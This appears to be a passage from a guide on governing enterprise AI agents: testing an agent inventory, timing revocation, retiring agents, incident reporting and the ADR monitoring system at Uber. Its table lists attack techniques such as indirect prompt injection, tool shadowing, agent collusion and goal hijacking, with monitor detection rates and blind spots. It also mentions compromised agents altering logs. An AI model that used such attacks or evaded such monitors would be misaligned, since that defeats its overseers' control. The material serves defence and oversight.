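Managers often rank agents by how much the business depends on them. At Brackwater, the invoice agent would come first, because it handles £8 million a year and the finance department would notice within an hour if it stopped. The add-on and the reporting script would come last. The security team would then spend December on an agent that already has a tested limit and leave the customer database token in the shared folder.

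Business importance does matter when the team plans a fix. Switching off the add-on for a day would annoy 23 people, but switching off the invoice agent could delay payments to every supplier. The team can record importance beside the rank and use it to decide when and how carefully to make a change.

Leaving out the abandoned script is an easier mistake to make. It has no owner to fill in a form, it produces no activity for a scan to detect, and somebody could fairly argue that a script that no longer runs isn't an agent. Without it, Brackwater's list would look complete, with five agents that each have an owner and a sensible first action. The team would have no reason to look in the shared folder, and anyone who left the company with a copy of the token could still read and change all 60,000 customer records.

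## Testing the inventory and keeping it current

An inventory can look complete even if half the owners have left and nobody has ever tried the off switches. The security team can find out by checking its entries against live systems with four tests:

| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Pick ten live agent credentials at random and trace each one to a register entry and an owner | All ten, and each owner confirms that the agent is theirs |
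| Pick one agent and reconstruct yesterday's actions from the logs | Every action that changed or sent something has a known trigger, tool call and account |
| Revoke one agent's access and time it | Every system refuses the agent within 15 minutes |
| Attempt an action that a listed control should stop | The control refuses it and logs the refusal, and ordinary work still goes through |

These pass marks are starting points, not an industry standard. The team should run all four tests as soon as it has a first inventory, then repeat them every quarter with different agents.

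### Running the tests

The credentials test has to sample from live systems, such as the identity provider and cloud accounts, because a sample from the register can't reveal an agent that the register lacks. The tester draws credentials at random and works out what uses each one, setting aside those that belong to ordinary programs, until the sample has ten that belong to agents. A credential that nobody can explain counts as a failure. Brackwater's abandoned reporting script would have failed because its token still worked and the script had no owner.

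One failure proves that the register has a gap, but ten passes don't prove that it has none. Suppose one in ten of a company's agent credentials has no entry. The chance that a sample of ten misses all of them is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

To have a 95% chance of catching a gap that size, the team would need to check 29 credentials. A company with only 30 should check them all. The test also misses agents that use employees' logins, so the tester should ask a few heavy users of AI what runs under their accounts.

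The reconstruction test checks whether a security team can prove what an agent did as well as what it may do, a question Goli (2026) raises in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI Agent*. Someone who didn't build the agent should run the test, starting from the records of the systems it acts on. If the retailer's payment system shows 46 refunds yesterday and the tester can explain only 43 of them from the agent's logs, the agent fails, because the other three are the ones an investigator would most want to understand. In a survey by Kore.ai, which sells software for building and managing agents, 70% of more than 400 IT business leaders at large US organisations said they had seen an agent failure that their teams couldn't trace (Salivio, 2026, *Kore.ai survey says firms face unmanaged AI agent risk*).

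The revocation test measures the time from when the on-call engineer gets the message to when every system the agent uses has refused a request from it. Clicking "disable" doesn't end the test, because a system may still accept a token it issued earlier. If stopping the real agent would hold up payments to suppliers, the team can use a test copy that signs in the same way.

Pogorelec reports that detection and response averaged 15 hours in the Trellix survey. In that time, a support agent that sends an email every 20 seconds can send 2,700 emails, compared with 45 in 15 minutes. Revocation takes up only some of the 15 hours, but it is the part a team can easily practise.

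The control test has to bypass the model. Suppose Brackwater caps its invoice agent's payments at £20,000 a day. If the tester sends a malicious invoice and the model ignores it, the tester learns nothing about the cap. The tester should instead use the agent's account, in a test copy of the payment system, to request five £4,900 payments. The first four total £19,600, so the system should pay those and refuse the fifth. The tester then records the date and result in the inventory's evidence column.

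Some controls that companies list don't stop anything. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security, 66% of respondents said they had clear guardrails on what agents may do. But when an agent exceeded its scope, only 11% blocked the action automatically, while 38% required a person's approval and 24% required a log entry. The controls column should state whether each control blocks an action, holds it for approval or only records it.

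### How quickly companies can stop an agent

Few security leaders think they could pass the revocation test. In Okta's June 2026 survey, 26% said they could revoke an agent's access within minutes and 55% within hours, while 5% said they couldn't identify or stop a rogue agent. Okta doesn't explain whether the 55% includes the 26%, so the share that would need longer than a few hours could be either 14% or 40%.

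Half of the organisations at Okta's highest maturity level could revoke access within minutes. But that level's definition includes automated, real-time access controls, so the result is close to true by definition.

IDC (2026), a market research company, found that 35% of security leaders couldn't shut down a rogue agent once it was running, compared with 5% in Okta's survey. The surveys' different samples and wording probably explain much of the gap. For example, a company may be able to cancel an agent's credential but not stop the program.

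*AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 214 leaders that the platform Gather ran in November for the vendor NewCore. Two thirds of the leaders said they couldn't cut off an agent in one step. At most of the companies, agents could sign in with the credentials of the person they worked for, and most companies used at least three sign-in methods. An engineer might therefore have to stop the same agent separately in each system.

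Companies that named an owner for every agent were almost three times as likely to have a single off switch. The survey can't show whether naming owners led to the off switches, but an owner gives the on-call engineer someone to ask. All these figures are based on what leaders reported, so a company should trust its own timed test more.

### Events that reopen an entry

An entry needs another look whenever something it depends on changes:

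| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New tool or MCP server | The three yes-or-no questions, and what the tool allows in combination with the others |
| New model, including a fallback | Any test that passed because the old model refused an attack |
| Wider access | Whether the purpose requires it, and whether the agent's rank changes |
| New owner | Whether that person accepts the entry and knows how to stop the agent |
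| New source of outside text | The threats from hostile text and poisoned memory |
| An incident, or an action that someone had to reverse | The rows involved, and other agents with the same weakness |

The team shouldn't rely on people remembering to report these events. The identity provider can send an alert when an agent's permissions change, and the code repository can require the security team's approval before anyone edits an MCP configuration file. HR can add agents to the checklist it uses when an employee leaves. NewCore's chief executive told Zorz that a spreadsheet "goes stale the day the owner leaves" and recommended recording the owner alongside the agent's account in the identity provider, which works only if the agent has its own account.

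Other events can create agents that the inventory doesn't yet list. IF4IT's *Enterprise AI Governance Best Practices* recommends repeating the search on a regular schedule and after platform upgrades, suppliers' feature releases, reorganisations and acquisitions. It also advises recording unapproved agents, because a list of only approved agents leaves out agents that the security team most needs to examine.

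Between full searches, the team can follow the advice of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners to compare the register with the agents actually running. A weekly comparison can sort agents into three groups:

1. If an agent is running and has an entry, the team compares its current permissions with the recorded ones.
2. If it is running without an entry, the team finds its owner and either registers it or cuts off its access.
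3. If it has an entry but isn't running, the team asks the owner whether to retire it.

The agencies recommend blocking every unregistered agent. A company with a new register should first spend a few weeks only reporting what it would have blocked, because an unfamiliar account might be running an essential process such as payroll.

### Retiring agents

Only 21% of companies in the Token Security survey had a formal process for retiring agents, so many old agents keep their permissions and credentials. The Cloud Security Alliance calls this "retirement debt". Pilot projects are a common source. According to Compare the Cloud, companies had paused, discontinued or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, many of which still had live access. The 31% figure appears to come from EMA's survey for Cequence.

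Before the team retires an agent, its owner confirms that nobody needs it, and the team checks whether anything else uses its credentials. The team then revokes the credentials, including any access employees granted by clicking "Allow", and removes the agent's schedule and other triggers. It also removes the agent from the list of agents that other agents can call. Finally, someone tries the old credentials to make sure they no longer work. The agent's entry should stay in the register, marked as retired, because an investigator may need it a year later.

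Expiry dates on credentials make a pilot harder to forget. If the credentials stop working after 90 days unless the owner renews them, an abandoned pilot loses its access without anyone having to revoke it.

### Monitoring agents as they work

The four tests sample behaviour on a single day, but monitoring can check for trouble every day. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system that had run at the ride-hailing company Uber for more than ten months. It covered over 7,200 company machines and more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. Most of the researchers worked at Uber.

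A small program on each MacBook reads the local records of three coding assistants, Cursor, Cline and Claude Code, every hour. It collects the user's prompts, the agent's reasoning, every tool call with its result, and details of the MCP servers and software packages on the machine. Ordinary security software might show that an agent read a secret key and contacted a website. With ADR, an analyst can also see that the user had only asked for a summary of a Jira ticket.

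A language model screens every session and passes anything suspicious to a second model for closer study. The second model can look up the tools' source code, known attack methods and company policies. Before deployment, a separate part of the system generates new variants of known attacks to improve the detector.

Li and colleagues classify attacks into five tactics and 17 techniques, drawing on ATLAS, OWASP's work, published incidents and Uber's own data. They tested ADR on 302 tasks, of which 42 were malicious:

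| Tactic | Techniques | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access and execution | Insecure supply chain; indirect prompt injection; control-flow hijacking; code interpreter abuse; insecure output handling; tools that turn malicious after approval | 13 of 19 |
| Permission abuse | Exploiting excessive tool permissions; agent identity spoofing | 1 of 5 |
| Security control bypass | Tool shadowing (a malicious tool that displaces a real one); manipulating invented tool names; collusion between malicious agents | 5 of 5 |
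| Reasoning and data manipulation | Unvetted MCP servers; data poisoning; long-term goal hijacking; time-based data attacks | 5 of 9 |
| Operational impact | Exhausting resources through an agent; overloading the model | 4 of 4 |

ADR caught 28 of the 42 attacks (67%) and raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. Three other detectors each caught 8 to 17 attacks and raised 30 to 40 false alarms. On AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection, ADR caught all 38 attacks and wrongly flagged three of 55 harmless tasks.

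In daily use, however, Uber's analysts judged 49% of ADR's alerts to be false alarms, often from harmless work on large codebases. Another 34% were real problems, and 17% were accurate alerts about harmless activity, mostly by Uber's own security testers. These results are compatible with the earlier test, because a tool with a true false-alarm rate of 1% could still raise none in 260 tasks. At that rate, it would raise about 100 false alarms in every 10,000 harmless sessions. Nobody knows how many attacks ADR missed at Uber, because the analysts labelled only the sessions that raised an alert.

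The first model's screening caused some of the misses in the test. When Li and colleagues sent every task straight to the second model, detection rose to about 80%, with two false alarms and a 29% higher cost. Both models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now well behind the best available, so a version built on newer models might catch more.

Permission abuse may remain hard to detect even with better models. Five attacks are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but an agent that misuses a permission it has can look much like one doing its job. To distinguish them, a detector needs information about the agent's purpose, which the register records. Information about tools matters too, since detection fell to 57% when the second model couldn't look up their source code.

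ADR also found hundreds of passwords, keys and other credentials that had accidentally left Uber's network through agents. The alerts often came too late, so Uber added a filter that scans prompts before the assistant receives them. Of the 212 credentials the filter flagged, 206 (97%) were real, but that percentage doesn't account for any it missed.

Monitoring can show what agents do and which tools they use, including tools missing from the register. But ADR monitors only three assistants on company laptops, so it would miss an agent on a supplier's server. It would also miss Brackwater's exposed token until someone used it, and might miss it even then. An alert is much less useful if nobody knows who owns the agent or how to stop it.

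Prompts can contain private information, so monitoring also needs limits. Uber removes secrets from the stored records where it can, gives only security staff access to the records, and keeps them for 13 months.

### What an incident report has to record

A report on a compromised agent has to explain a whole sequence of steps, rather than one bad answer. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to propose what it should contain. For several items, they distinguish between what the agent was able to do by design and what it did during the incident. The table arranges most of their list that way:

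| Subject | Before the incident | During the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | What the agent could do without approval | What it did without approval |
| Tools | Available tools and their versions | Calls, arguments and responses |
| Authority | The agent's identity and whom or what it should trust | Who started the task, who delegated it and which tokens the agent used |
| Data and memory | Data sources and their versions | Everything it read and every change it wrote |
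| Other agents | Which agents should work together, and how they communicate | Which agents took part, and their messages |

The report also needs to include the conversation with the user, the model's reasoning and any actions on the operating system. Recording an identifier for each token is safer than copying a working key.

A good inventory supplies much of the "before" column, but the other column depends on logs turned on in advance. At a NIST workshop on AI incidents, Robert Saul of AWS's incident response team recommended listing AI assets and the necessary logs before an incident. The text that misled an agent may exist only briefly, so Pustozerova and colleagues want companies to save the full context in a form that nobody can secretly alter. They also warn that the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short for an attack that builds up slowly, as memory poisoning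 can.

Reports carry risks because a compromised agent might alter its logs, and an attacker could provoke an incident to make a company disclose confidential details. The company should therefore keep the full evidence private, share only what each reader needs, and not let the compromised agent write the report. The proposed list is preliminary and based on expert opinion rather than a trial on real incidents, so a small company could reasonably start with the table.

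Suppose the refund agent sends one customer's address to another. The report shows that the email tool accepted any recipient, although the inventory listed a control that was supposed to allow replies only to the address on the account. The team clears the evidence for that control, fixes the control and reruns its test, then searches the register for other agents with the same email tool. For more complicated failures, the Five Eyes agencies recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory, a method for finding causes across the whole system rather than in one faulty part.

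Security teams can also use minor mistakes to improve the inventory. Salivio reports that 79% of respondents in the Kore.ai survey had needed to reverse something an agent did. After each reversal, a team can fix the relevant entry before a similar mistake does lasting damage.

### Whether to restrict agents instead

One objection is that an inventory goes out of date so quickly that companies should instead spend the money on restricting what any agent can do. In *How to move from AI discovery to AI enforcement*, LaPorte (2026) distinguishes between discovery, which finds the AI, and enforcement, which has to stop it.

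The objection is partly right. Suppose each of a company's agents changes its tools, model, access or owner an average of twice a year, at random times. Without updates, about 15% of the entries would be wrong a month after a full review, and 39% after three months. Some restrictions also work on agents nobody has found. According to SC Magazine UK, the NCSC recommends blocking agents' network connections by default and allowing only the necessary ones. An unregistered agent on a server with that restriction couldn't send data to an unapproved website.

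But somebody has to decide which connections are necessary, and that requires knowing which agents run there and what they do. Blocking too much also causes problems. NewCore's chief executive told Zorz that if companies block everything that should need approval, work stops, "so teams allow it". In NewCore's survey, half the leaders named at least one action that their agents could take without approval but shouldn't.

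More sophisticated restrictions need even more information. Tallam proposes limiting an agent to permissions that everyone in the delegation chain holds, and narrowing or pausing a risky action instead of simply refusing it. The system would need a record of who delegated what to whom and what each had permission to do. Tallam has tested the core software but has not run the full system against a benchmark with live agents.

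Restrictions can also go out of date. Compare the Cloud reports that most organisations limit agents' MCP connections to an approved list, but fewer than half of those organisations regularly audit the list. A company that abandoned its inventory would still have to maintain its approved lists.

A company can start with restrictions that need little knowledge of individual agents, such as a spending cap in the payment system and short lifetimes for new credentials. It can then refuse to issue credentials to any agent without a register entry and an owner, so that updating the register becomes part of deploying an agent. This rule wouldn't cover existing keys or borrowed logins, so the team has to keep searching for them.
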